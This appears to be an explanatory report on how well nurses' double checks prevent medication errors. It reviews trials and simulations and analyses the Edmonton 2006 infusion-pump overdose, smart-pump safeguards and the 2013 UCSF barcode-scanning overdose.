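The best-known review of the subject is *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, including Westbrook. It covered 13 studies, six of which measured only how often nurses carried out the checks. The reviewers rated three of the 13 as good quality. Of these, one found significantly fewer errors with double checking, one found no significant association and one reported only adherence to the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded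 that the evidence was insufficient, as Alsulami and colleagues had in a 2012 review that found only three quantitative studies.

The good-quality study with a positive result followed 1,058 doses on four wards of a Finnish hospital for adults. Its odds ratio of 0.44 (0.27 to 0.72) is much more favourable than anything from Sydney. If its checks were independent, it would be the best ward evidence for independent checking, but accounts conflict on whether they were. Koyama and colleagues list them as independent, while Westbrook and colleagues later wrote that the Finnish study had not defined double checking.

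The largest study in the review, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on Australian geriatric wards. Researchers found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. According to *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018), even those researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically. The 1992 researchers relied on charts and incident reports, while the Sydney researchers watched nurses directly and found hundreds of errors per 1,000 doses. Different patients, drugs and definitions account for some of that gap, but studies based on reports probably miss most errors.

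ISMP's 2019 article on independent double checks is more favourable, saying there is enough evidence that they are worth the effort if hospitals use them judiciously. Westbrook and colleagues quoted that statement and replied that neither the review nor their own results supported it. They called for a randomised trial at several hospitals that would also measure costs.

ISMP had cited studies in which independent checks detected up to 95% of errors, which would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Both 95% figures come from studies of dispensing and pharmacy orders. Conditions there can be quite different from those on a ward, where a nurse interrupts a colleague to look at a syringe. ISMP's table also includes a study of anaesthesia in which a second person detected 58% of errors, which would reduce the same 10% rate only to 4.2%.

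ISMP also replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019). It argued that all seven studies that compared error rates had found fewer errors with double checking, and it counted both of the good-quality ones as positive. The second of these was a simulation trial with two planted errors, in which the advantage of pairs was clearer for one error than for the other. The claim about all seven studies is hard to support. In a study of 12 rural American hospitals, nine of ten errors reached the patient where staff used double checks, compared with 16 of 23 where they used single checks. These numbers are too small to show that double checks did worse, but they do not show a reduction either.

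ISMP's better argument is that researchers have rarely studied double checks limited to high-alert drugs. Only two studies in the review tested such checks, while more than half covered all types of medicine. ISMP advises using independent checks sparingly, including for children, because staff who have to do too many cannot do them properly. The Sydney hospital required a check for 69% of the doses that researchers observed, so its results are evidence against a policy that ISMP does not recommend.

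ISMP gives an example of the alternative from chemotherapy, where the dose often depends on the patient's body surface area. A hospital might find that the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate this area, while no one checks whether the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Having the nurse practitioner check the treatment day instead would cover something the other checks miss.

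It is unproven that nurses would check independently if they had fewer checks to do. In Sydney, nurses also primed nearly all of the optional checks, even though they did not have to request them. Habits formed on the mandatory checks may explain this, but the finding suggests that reducing the number of checks would not be enough by itself.

Studies of selective checking are few and weak. One American trial in the review by Koyama and colleagues assigned hospital units to single or double checks of insulin, a high-alert drug, and covered 5,238 injections. The odds ratio for errors with double rather than single checks was 0.85 (0.59 to 1.21) after researchers allowed for repeated injections by the same nurse. This probably overstates any benefit of double checking, because nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records for errors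 in the single-check group.

More recent evidence is mixed. Westbrook cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, the researchers found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital. This challenges ISMP more directly than the Sydney study does, because ISMP thinks second checks are most worthwhile for high-risk drugs. But intensive care patients die for many reasons, so a few extra deaths from drug errors would be hard to detect in the overall figures.

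*Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, found that units where a second person checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that checked all drugs (odds ratio 6.00, 2.11 to 18.6). Units with no second check reported that many errors less often than units that checked only high-alert drugs (9 of 24 compared with 24 of 35). They should have done worse if leaving drugs unchecked explained the difference. The survey relied on the units' own reports and did not adjust for differences between them, so the units with selective checks may have been larger or more willing to report their mistakes.

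## Simulation trials of one nurse against two

In a simulation, researchers plant the errors, so they know how many there are. They can also decide who checks alone and who checks with a colleague, whereas the Sydney nurses often made that choice themselves. Researchers can also require pairs to check independently, which pairs of nurses on wards hardly ever do.

### The 2026 trial of independent checks

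Westbrook and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026. Working two at a time in 41 two-hour sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave sets of medicines that contained deliberate errors. Each session included both single checks and independent double checks. The researchers randomised their order and the sets of medicines, so neither practice nor an easy set should have favoured one kind of check.

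In the independent condition, each nurse had to check the five rights separately. Westbrook calls such checks asynchronous, meaning the two nurses do each step at different times.

The nurses gave 1,160 doses, with 640 chances to detect an error, and detected 72.2% of the errors.

| Nurses | Errors detected by one nurse | Errors detected by an independent pair | Prediction for a pair with unrelated misses |
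|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Overall, a second nurse cut the share of missed errors by a third, from 33.7% to 22.3%. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with two nurses than with one (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%).

All of the benefit came from experienced nurses. They missed 36.8% of errors alone and 17.5% in pairs, and their adjusted detection rate was 26% higher in pairs (interval 11% to 44% higher). For early-career nurses, the adjusted detection rate was 2% lower in pairs (interval 14% lower to 11% higher), so the drop in detection from 73.0% to 67.0% could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups is harder to attribute to chance, since their intervals barely touch. But experience was a secondary analysis,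 and a cut-off other than five years might have given a different result.

When working alone, early-career nurses did better than experienced nurses. Westbrook calls this difference significant but does not explain it. Newer nurses may follow the steps of a check more closely, while experienced ones rely more on recognising a familiar drug and dose. If so, experienced nurses had more to gain from a colleague, but that would not explain why early-career nurses gained nothing.

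### How far the pairs fell short of independence

The predictions in the table are calculated from the joint-miss formula with the covariance set to zero, which means squaring the miss rate of a nurse working alone. One nurse missed 33.7% of errors, so if two nurses' misses were unrelated, the pair would miss 11.4% and catch 88.6%. The real pairs achieved about half of the predicted improvement over one nurse. If each nurse checked as well in a pair as alone, the correlation between their misses was about 0.5 overall and 0.17 for experienced nurses.

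Pairs of early-career nurses caught 67.0% of errors, while those working alone caught 73.0%. Correlated misses alone can't explain the difference, because even if both nurses missed exactly the same errors, the pair would still catch 73.0%. Unless the difference is due to chance, either the nurses checked less carefully when they had a partner, or one of them noticed an error and the pair let it through anyway.

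The predictions are rough because they don't account for some errors being harder to find than others, which makes two nurses more likely to miss the same ones. A pair that falls short of 88.6% may therefore still have worked quite independently. The single-check rates are also uncertain. For experienced nurses, the confidence interval runs from 56.5% to 69.4%, which gives predictions from 81% to 91%. The observed 82.5% is within that range, so the experienced pairs may have done as well as fully independent checkers would.

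Sampling error cannot explain the early-career shortfall so easily. Even with the lowest plausible single-check rate, 63.6%, the predicted rate for pairs is 87%, well above their highest plausible rate of 75.4%. Mixed pairs do not explain the shortfall either, because an early-career nurse working with an experienced one should catch about 90% of errors if their misses are unrelated.

### Less effort from the first checker

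The researchers' explanation is *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than a solo one. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the classic examples of people who clap more quietly or pull less hard on a rope in a group. To test for social loafing, the trial compared nurses checking alone with nurses checking first in a pair. Early-career nurses' detection was 26% higher when they checked alone.

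If that 26% is relative, like the trial's other percentages, early-career nurses caught about 58% of errors as first checkers. This explains only part of the shortfall. If the second nurse still caught 73% of errors and the two nurses' misses were unrelated, the pair would catch about 89%, only 4 points below the original prediction of 92.7%. If the second nurse also caught only 58%, the pair would catch 82%, still 15 points above the observed 67.0%. Matching the observed rate would also require a correlation of about 0.6 between their misses.

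Going by the same figures, second checkers appear to have caught only about one in five of the errors that an early-career first checker missed. This low rate needs explaining as much as the first nurse's loss of effort does. The second nurse may also have made less effort, found the same errors hard to spot, or failed to persuade the first nurse.

Westbrook's 2026 opinion article could mislead readers about these results. It says that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". If this is read as a claim about pairs, it contradicts the trial, in which pairs detected more errors than single nurses. The 10% probably refers to the individual nurse, who detected fewer errors as first checker than when checking alone. A pair can still detect more errors than one nurse even if each member detects slightly fewer.

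People do not always loaf when they know that someone else will repeat their work. Cymek, a psychologist in Berlin, had volunteers look for the letter E in images made to resemble mammograms. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second member of a team whose members could not see each other's marks. The supposed team members searched as long and as thoroughly as those working alone. One person found 40% of the letters. When Cymek later combined the team members' results, a team found 71%, compared with about 64% expected if the two members' misses were independent.

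The volunteers were strangers to each other and equally new to the task. Nurses usually know how senior a colleague is, and Cymek notes that loafing is more likely when people expect their partner to perform well. Zhao and colleagues add that a junior nurse may hesitate to question what a senior one has prepared. The early-career nurses in the trial may have relied on experienced colleagues, even though experienced nurses working alone caught fewer errors on average than early-career nurses did.

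### Two earlier simulations

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking. The nurses treated a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The scenario deliberately included a wrong vial and a wrong weight-based dose. An ISMP table in ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* gives the detection rates.

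| Error | Single check | Double check | Prediction for a pair with unrelated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% |
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% |

The pairs in this trial did better on both errors than the squared miss rates predict. That would be remarkable in a large trial, but 43 pairs leave only about 21 in each group. The 9% and 33% represent about two pairs and seven, a difference that chance could produce. The wrong-vial result is firmer, but the prediction for it is uncertain. If single nurses would find 70% of such errors, which a group this small cannot rule out, the prediction rises to 91%, and a perfect score from 21 pairs would not be very surprising.

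A checker could find the wrong vial by reading the label, but had to calculate from the patient's weight to find the wrong dose. The calculation is easier to check independently than the label, yet two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose. Perhaps neither nurse in those pairs did the calculation, in which case keeping their answers separate would not have helped.

In some pairs, according to ISMP, a more experienced second nurse talked an inexperienced first nurse out of acting on a suspected error. Blinding cannot prevent this, because it happens when the two compare their conclusions. One remedy would be a rule that nobody gives the drug until both nurses have rechecked the order or asked a pharmacist.

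The third simulation was in a children's hospital in Derby, England. In *Medication errors in children*, Alsulami (2013) had 21 nurses prepare medicines for dummy patients, alone and in pairs on different days. No nurse did the same scenario twice. Many of the planted problems were in the orders or the patient's records, so a nurse could prepare a dose exactly as ordered and still be wrong to give it. One six-year-old "patient" was due a dose of paracetamol, but another part of her chart showed that she had been given paracetamol two hours earlier. She was also due gentamicin, an antibiotic, but the result of a blood test for its level was missing.

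Single nurses detected 49 of 76 planted problems (64%), and pairs detected 37 of 42 (88%). If two nurses' misses were unrelated, a pair's miss rate would be the square of a single nurse's, and pairs would detect 87% of problems, almost exactly what these pairs did.

That result fits badly with the idea that a second check must be independent to work well, because these pairs probably did not work independently. Nurses at this hospital seldom calculated doses independently in Alsulami's ward study, and 85% gave only an incomplete definition of double checking in Alsulami's survey there. A second nurse may have noticed the earlier paracetamol because it was on the chart, whatever her colleague had told her about the dose.

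But the numbers are small, and the design may have favoured pairs. The investigators gave nurses feedback after every session, so nurses who worked alone first could have applied that feedback when they worked in a pair. The investigators also recorded the errors themselves and knew which nurses were in pairs.

### Independent and primed checks remain uncompared

All three simulations compared one nurse with two, and none compared independent pairs with primed ones. The experienced nurses' gain in the 2026 trial could therefore come from independence or just from a second person's attention. To separate these two explanations, a trial would need a third group, in which the first nurse announces her answer before the second one checks. ISMP says none of the studies in the 2019 review compared error rates for the two kinds of check. According to *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication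 administration errors*, only three of its 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished between them.

The closest comparison is Cymek's second experiment, in which the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had scripted the marks to be all correct for the first three-quarters of the images and absent from the last quarter, as though a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but found about as many of the unmarked letters in the last quarter as people working alone did.

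Combined teams found 67% of the letters in that quarter, compared with 70% for the blinded teams in the first experiment. This 3-point gap is very weak evidence of a difference, because each group had about 20 people and the two figures come from separate experiments. The experiment also tested only half of the problem with priming, since the scripted partner sometimes missed a letter but never marked a wrong one. A nurse who announces "5 units" when the dose should be 3, by contrast, gives her colleague a wrong answer to agree with.

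Another study in the ISMP table suggests that error detection depends heavily on whether the second nurse performs the relevant step at all. Second nurses detected 15% of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that did not mention the patient's identifiers, and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the identifiers. Such a prompt isn't priming in the sense used for double checks, because the nurse learns where to look but not what she will find. A hospital could add one even if its nurses continued to work side by side.

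### From the simulation to the ward

Detection rates on wards are probably lower than in these simulations. The 2026 trial had more than one chance to detect an error for every two doses, so nurses had good reason to stay suspicious. In Alsulami's survey, about half of the nurses could not remember making or finding any errors during double checks in the previous month. Cymek describes a *low-prevalence effect* in tasks such as baggage screening, where people who rarely find a target become more likely to miss one. This effect would lower detection rates for both single nurses and pairs, but simulations cannot show whose rate would fall more.

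In the 2026 trial, independent double checks took about five minutes longer (2.1 to 7.8 minutes) per set of medicines than single checks. Alsulami found that single and double checks took a similar time, but double checks still use about twice as much staff time because they need two nurses. Westbrook reports that the overwhelming majority of nurses in the 2026 trial thought independent double checks were impossible on busy wards.

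The researchers concluded that independent checking may be unsuitable as a universal strategy and that hospitals might do better to strengthen single checking. Westbrook would let nurses judge when a second check is worthwhile. The mixed results and the extra time support the case against universal checks. They give weaker support to the title of Westbrook's article, which calls double checks ineffective, because experienced nurses missed less than half as many errors in pairs as they did alone. The trial is consistent with ISMP's advice to reserve independent checks for a few high-risk tasks, but did not test it.

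A five-year British research programme that began in January 2025 will develop a single-check procedure, then test whether fewer double checks reduce costs without increasing harm to patients (Halligan, 2025). Halligan says there is no evidence that double checking reduces errors, which overlooks the positive results of the two earlier simulations. The programme's *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (2026) covers a feasibility study of ending "unnecessary" double checks in hospitals. Which checks are unnecessary may depend on the nurses as well as the drug, since in the 2026 trial a second nurse helped only the experienced group.

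## Edmonton 2006: an infusion pump overdose that two nurses had checked

On 31 July 2006, two nurses at the Cross Cancer Institute in Edmonton, Canada, checked the settings of an infusion pump and accepted a rate 24 times too high. The patient, a 43-year-old woman with advanced cancer at the back of the nose, received four days' worth of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil in about four hours. She died 22 days later. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) reconstructs the check from interviews, records and a test of the same model of pump. The published version omits the hospital's name, which Medical News Today reported.

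### How both nurses accepted the wrong rate

The doctor had ordered 5,250 mg over four days, through a portable pump that the woman would take away with her. The order gave neither the volume nor the hourly rate, and the pump needed both. To get the rate, a nurse had to do three divisions, using the bag's concentration of 45.57 mg per mL:

- 5,250 mg ÷ 4 days = 1,312.5 mg a day
- 1,312.5 mg ÷ 45.57 mg per mL = 28.8 mL a day
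- 28.8 mL ÷ 24 hours = 1.2 mL an hour

The first nurse used the calculator on a computer, stopped after the second division and took 28.8 as the hourly rate. The pharmacy label seemed to confirm this figure because it gave the rate as 28.8 mL per 24 hours, followed by the correct 1.2 mL per hour in brackets. The nurse compared the figure with the label before entering the rate into the pump (Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, 2007, *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*).

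The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion. A rate of 28.8 mL an hour was normal for other drugs at the clinic, so it did not look odd.

A second nurse came to do the "chemo check" on the way to another task. Unable to find a calculator, this nurse worked out the rate mentally and on scrap paper, then confirmed the settings and locked the pump. (Medical News Today mentions only one nurse, who both made the error and lacked a calculator.) ISMP Canada does not give the second nurse's calculation. This nurse most likely also left out the division by 24, though they may have already seen 28.8 on the pump and stopped when they got the same figure.

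The infusion began between 2:30 and 3 pm. Between 6:30 and 7 pm the woman heard the pump beeping and found the bag empty. These times are consistent with the wrong rate of 28.8 mL an hour. The dose and concentration imply about 115 mL of fluid, which would last 4 hours at that rate and 96 hours at the intended 1.2 mL an hour. ISMP Canada elsewhere puts the volume at 130 mL, which would have lasted four and a half hours at the wrong rate. The woman had also received a planned dose of cisplatin, another toxic drug, that day, and fluorouracil had no antidote.

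### Which steps were independent

ISMP Canada describes the check as "not truly independent" but does not say what the first nurse told the second. The two nurses shared more in some of the steps it describes than in others.

| Step | First nurse | Second nurse | Independent or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the rate | Used the computer's calculator | Worked mentally and on paper | Separate working, but perhaps after seeing 28.8 |
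| Compare with the label | Found 28.8 | Not recorded | Shared, if the second nurse used the label |
| Check the pump | Entered 28.8 | Confirmed the entry | Shared, because the pump displayed the first nurse's answer |
| Sign the record | Signed for 5,250 mg | Signed for 5,250 mg | Shared, and without any rate to compare |

Both nurses signed for the correct total dose. The administration record had no space for the rate because nurses copied the record from an order that did not include a rate.

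The label made this slip harder for either nurse to notice. Using the wrong concentration would have given a result that matched nothing on the label, which would probably have prompted another look. Leaving out the last division instead gave the most prominent number on the label, which the pharmacy's computer had printed correctly but the nurses read in the wrong unit.

ISMP Canada tested the pump and label with nurses at an Ontario cancer clinic who had not used that model before. In three of five complete run-throughs, the nurse entered incorrect data. One of the three entered 28.8 mL an hour. She confirmed that rate when an assistant playing the second nurse asked her to, and again when the tester asked whether it made sense for about 130 mL over four days. Five run-throughs are too few to estimate how often nurses would make this mistake, but they make it hard to blame the overdose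 on two unusually careless nurses.

A different check had worked earlier in the same patient's treatment. The pharmacist who reviewed her order had also miscalculated, but a technician noticed that the pharmacist's volume of fluorouracil did not match the volume the pharmacy computer had produced separately. The two answers compared later at the pump apparently agreed, so nobody had a reason to go back to the order.

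Estimating how long the bag would last could have exposed the error. At roughly 30 mL an hour, a 130 mL bag lasts a little over four hours, but the order was for four days. This estimate takes one division and does not repeat the steps of the original calculation. ISMP Canada recommended teaching nurses to estimate this way.

The investigators listed sixteen causes in order of priority and put the lack of a process for independent checks sixth. They ranked five causes higher: the missing rate in the order, the complicated calculation, the label, the poor fit between the documents and the pump, and the pump's lack of safeguards. That ranking seems right. A fully independent second calculation would have had a better chance of catching the error, but a rate printed clearly on the order would have made the calculation unnecessary.

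### What one incident can and cannot establish

An incident report shows how a particular check failed, but it can't be used to estimate how often checks fail. ISMP Canada investigated this infusion because the patient died. The hospital had no well-developed system for reporting near misses, so the investigators could not count the wrong infusion rates that a second nurse had corrected.

ISMP Canada found seven similar fluorouracil overdoses, all fatal, and an eighth patient who survived after receiving only a third of the planned cisplatin. Staff had set the survivor's pump to 48 mL an hour instead of 2, again 24 times too fast. In one of the fatal cases, staff had set the pump to 83.3 mL an hour instead of 83.3 mg. Mix-ups between units recur, but these reports contain no count of infusions that ran correctly, and a fatal overdose is more likely to be reported than a harmless one.

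The hospital immediately added a third check. Patients with portable pumps had to stay for an hour after the infusion began, and a clinic nurse then checked the order and settings again. At the infusion rate in the Edmonton case, a patient would have received a full day's dose by then, so this check could limit an overdose but not prevent it.

The pharmacy also removed the 24-hour rate from its label and added a brightly coloured label with the information needed to program the pump. Three months after the overdose, an ISMP Canada observer watched two nurses set up another patient's pump. Both worked from the old white label and seemed to ignore the new one. The second nurse opened the saved settings and compared them with the label the first nurse had used.

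Dobish and colleagues report that the Alberta Cancer Board then decided to use elastomeric pumps for all fluorouracil infusions until smart portable pumps became available. An elastomeric pump delivers fluid at a fixed rate, so nobody has to program it, but staff can still choose the wrong pump. In one of the earlier deaths, staff had put fluorouracil into a pump that ran at 175 mL an hour instead of 2.

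### How a smart pump works

The Edmonton pump accepted any rate the nurse entered and did not display how long the infusion would last. A smart infusion pump compares the settings with a *drug library* of the hospital's standard concentrations, dosing units and safety limits for each drug. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, describe two main kinds of limit. A *soft limit* produces a warning that the nurse can override, but at a *hard limit* the nurse must change the settings or stop using the library.

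Nurses can bypass the library by running the pump in *basic mode*, where they enter the rate by hand without the library's limits. In *automatic programming*, the nurse scans the barcodes on the pump and the bag, and the electronic record sends the ordered settings to the pump.

| Feature | Errors it can catch | Would it have caught 28.8 mL an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | Doses outside the expected range, if the nurse acts on the warning | Perhaps; the nurse could have overridden it |
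| Hard limit | Doses beyond a fixed maximum | Yes, with a suitable limit for this treatment |
| Basic mode | None that depend on the library | No |
| Automatic programming | Typing mistakes, wrong selections and wrong doses that fall within the limits | Yes, if the order had contained the right rate |

The Edmonton pump was set to deliver about 1,312 mg an hour instead of 55, a rate that should exceed any sensible limit. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* tested limits for newborns by programming infusions at 2, 5 and 10 times the usual rate. The soft limits produced a warning for all 32 of the tenfold errors, but for only 38 of the 64 smaller ones. Some errors that started from a low dose stayed below the maximum.

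Limits are harder to set for chemotherapy because, as ISMP Canada notes, the dosing rules vary between treatments. A hospital would probably need a separate library entry for the four-day infusion, and the nurse would have to select it. Even then, a soft limit might not have prevented the overdose, because the first nurse had found 28.8 on the label, and the nurse in the Ontario test kept defending that number when questioned.

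Automatic pump programming could have removed the calculation from the bedside, but the order contained no rate, and the Edmonton ordering system was not connected to the pharmacy's computer. Someone would first have had to build the volume and rate into the electronic order. A mistake at that step would have reached the pump without any nurse calculating the rate.

### Errors that remain with smart pumps

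A library has no information about what the doctor ordered for a particular patient unless the pump is connected to the record. PSQH's *Smart Pumps, BCMA, and EMRs* gives the example of a nurse who selects dobutamine when the order was for dopamine. Another nurse might program heparin in units per hour when the doctor ordered units per kilogram per hour. If the resulting dose is within the limits for the selected drug, the pump gives no warning. ECRI's *What Is Infusion Pump Integration, and Which Models Offer It?* lists wrong selections and harmful doses within the limits as reasons to connect pumps to the record.

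Nurses also override most soft-limit warnings. Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions from 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Nurses used the library for 96% of the infusions and overrode 93% of these warnings. Many of the overrides were probably correct, since a warning can appear when a nurse deliberately gives a larger dose than usual. The data do not include the drug or the patient's condition, so the researchers could not tell justified overrides from dangerous ones.

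They counted 425,898 "good catches", of which 68% came from hard limits, although soft-limit warnings were about four times as common. The total probably overstates how many errors the pumps prevented, because every hard-limit alert counted as a catch, even though a nurse can respond to one by leaving the drug library.

Use of the library varies. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* reports that staff at one hospital used it for only 74% of 1.4 million infusions. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* describes a unit where nurses used basic mode for 11–16% of infusions, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they gave, and the remedy was a better library.

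Observers who compare running infusions with their orders find many differences, most of them harmless. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* covers 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts, with and without smart pumps. The researchers found errors in 11.5% of infusions and lesser discrepancies in 53%, but judged only 1.1% potentially harmful. In an American study of smart pumps reported by Infection Control Today, more than half of infusions had errors, mostly low-risk departures from hospital policy. The two studies counted different things as errors, so their error rates cannot show which country's infusions were safer.

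Changes that reduce total errors may also fail to reduce the dangerous ones. In a 2018 study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, several hospitals introduced a package of measures for smart pumps. The overall error rate fell, but the rate of potentially harmful errors did not.

### Does an automatically programmed pump still need a second nurse?

Automatic programming probably reduces errors, though the evidence is weak. *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025) found only three studies of how automatic programming affects administration errors. Two of them measured the kinds of error it could affect, and according to the review, these fell by 15.4% and 54.8%. Several of the reviewers, including Borrelli, worked for Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps.

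In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026) reviewed five studies, mainly to test whether AI tools could help with such reviews. Each study compared errors before and after a hospital connected its pumps but had no control group, so other changes in the same period, such as new training, could have caused some of the improvement. The reviewers rated all five at serious risk of bias.

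Some errors persist even when the pump is connected to the patient's record. Hospital Pharmacist's Letter's *Pump Up Safety With Smart Pumps* (2025) mentions incorrect scans, unclear warnings and staff who stop paying attention to alerts. *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 review of medication safety in intensive care, says ISMP's best practice is for the record to program the pump directly, but warns that staff may bypass the connection if programming by hand is quicker.

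This evidence does not settle whether a hospital should keep the second nurse's check. There appears to be no trial or guidance from 2025 or 2026 that directly compares automatically programmed pumps with and without that check. The reductions in the two reviews are for the technology, so they do not show what would happen if a hospital also dropped the check.

The evidence on manual checks of pump settings isn't encouraging either. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step containing the error but hadn't recognised it. Mistakes in calculating infusion rates or programming pumps were especially serious, and 14 of the 17 had major consequences. A resuscitation is much more hurried than a routine infusion, so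 nurses in a clinic may do better.

The best argument for keeping a second nurse is that the connection between the pump and the electronic record does not prevent some errors, such as mixed-up infusion lines, which ISMP thinks two people may catch better than a scanner. But a second nurse who only compares the pump's display with the record will not notice if the order itself is wrong.

For calculations that nurses still do by hand, Zhao and colleagues suggest that each nurse enter their own result and that the software flag any difference. This would have hidden the first Edmonton nurse's answer from the second, but it would have flagged nothing if both had entered 28.8. ISMP Canada asked manufacturers for pumps that calculate and display how long an infusion will last. Such a pump could have helped even if both nurses had made the same error, because either could have noticed that the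 screen showed four hours when the order said four days.

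## San Francisco 2013: a barcode scan that confirmed a wrong order

In 2013, a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of an antibiotic instead of one. The dose had seemed large to her, but the barcode scanner showed that it matched the order. Hours later the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

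Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine at UCSF, interviewed the people involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*. The hospital fired nobody and chose to be open about the case. Most of the published detail therefore comes from one physician writing about his own hospital and interviewing staff who already knew the outcome.

### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had come in for a colonoscopy. He already took the antibiotic, Septra, at home, one tablet twice a day. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) reports that a trainee doctor first ordered it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist told her to change the dose to 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total dose, but the software kept her earlier unit, so the new order was for 160 mg per kilogram.

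The published figures fit this explanation. At 160 mg each, 38½ tablets come to 6,160 mg, which is 160 mg per kilogram for someone who weighs 38.5 kg. That is light for a 16-year-old, but he had a rare condition that causes repeated infections and digestive trouble. Some accounts, including UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), give the number of tablets as 39, presumably rounding up.

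The doctor made the mistake while correcting her order at the pharmacist's request. The pharmacist's first check had worked, but it covered only the original order, and the replacement needed its own check.

### What each step compared

In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter describes five or six opportunities to catch the error after that.

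| Step | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | The order with, presumably, a usual dose | She ignored it |
| Alert to the pharmacist | The order with, presumably, a usual dose | The pharmacist ignored it |
| Dispensing robot | The packages with the order | It packed 38½ tablets |
| Nurse | The tablets with her sense of a normal dose | She had doubts but did not ask a colleague |
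| Barcode scanner | The packages with the order | It showed a match |

The two alerts were the only automated checks that could have used information from outside the order. They failed because staff saw so many alerts that they had stopped paying attention to them, just as nurses override most soft-limit warnings on infusion pumps. The pharmacist also shared a tiny room with three other people and was dealing with alerts about other drugs.

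Priming may also have played a part. If the pharmacist who approved the new order had also asked for 160 mg, they expected to see the number 160 and did, next to the wrong unit. Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter, remembered the book giving a different explanation, in which the pharmacist noticed the odd dose but trusted the doctor and assumed that it belonged to a new research protocol.

The robot had cost $7 million. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter, in a passage quoted on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the robot was so accurate. But the robot was accurate only at packing what the order specified. Wachter thinks a technician pouring tablets from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. In the blog post *The downsides of automating health care*, the surgeon Skeptical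 Scalpel (2015) makes a similar guess about pharmacists and nurses twenty years earlier. Both guesses are plausible for a dose this strange, but less so for one that was only double the correct dose.

The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Wachter adds that she did not want to look foolish. The boy was unlikely to object, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

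Wachter says everyone knew that the boy normally took one tablet twice a day. But after the doctor re-entered the order, apparently nobody compared it with that dose.

### Why the scan overcame the nurse's doubt

The robot had filled and labelled the packages from the wrong order, and the scanner then compared them with that same order, so they were bound to match unless the robot itself had made a mistake. In Wachter's words, at this stage "the barcode's job is to defend the order". He had specialised in patient safety for years but admits that he did not understand this until he analysed the case.

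The nurse had expected the barcode scan to settle whether the dose was right. She scanned one tablet, and the system called for 38 more. The scan checked only whether the tablets matched the order, but she doubted the order itself. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved it. She told Wachter that the system around her kept signaling that the dose was correct, but those signals all came from the same order.

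Carr calls her decision automation bias. The term fits loosely, because the scanner correctly reported that the tablets matched the order, whereas researchers have shown image readers wrong suggestions in experiments. No one can know how much the scan mattered, because she had other reasons to go ahead and might have given the tablets without it.

Scanning could make care much safer overall and still let more wrong orders reach patients, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 errors involve the wrong drug or patient and 100 are wrong orders. Without a scanner, a nurse misses 30% of each kind, or 300 errors in total. With a scanner, she still misses 270 of the first kind, but the scanner catches 90% of those, so only 27 get through. The scanner catches none of the wrong orders, and because a match reassures her, she now misses 50 of them instead of 30. The total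 falls from 300 to 77, but the share that are wrong orders rises from a tenth to about two-thirds.

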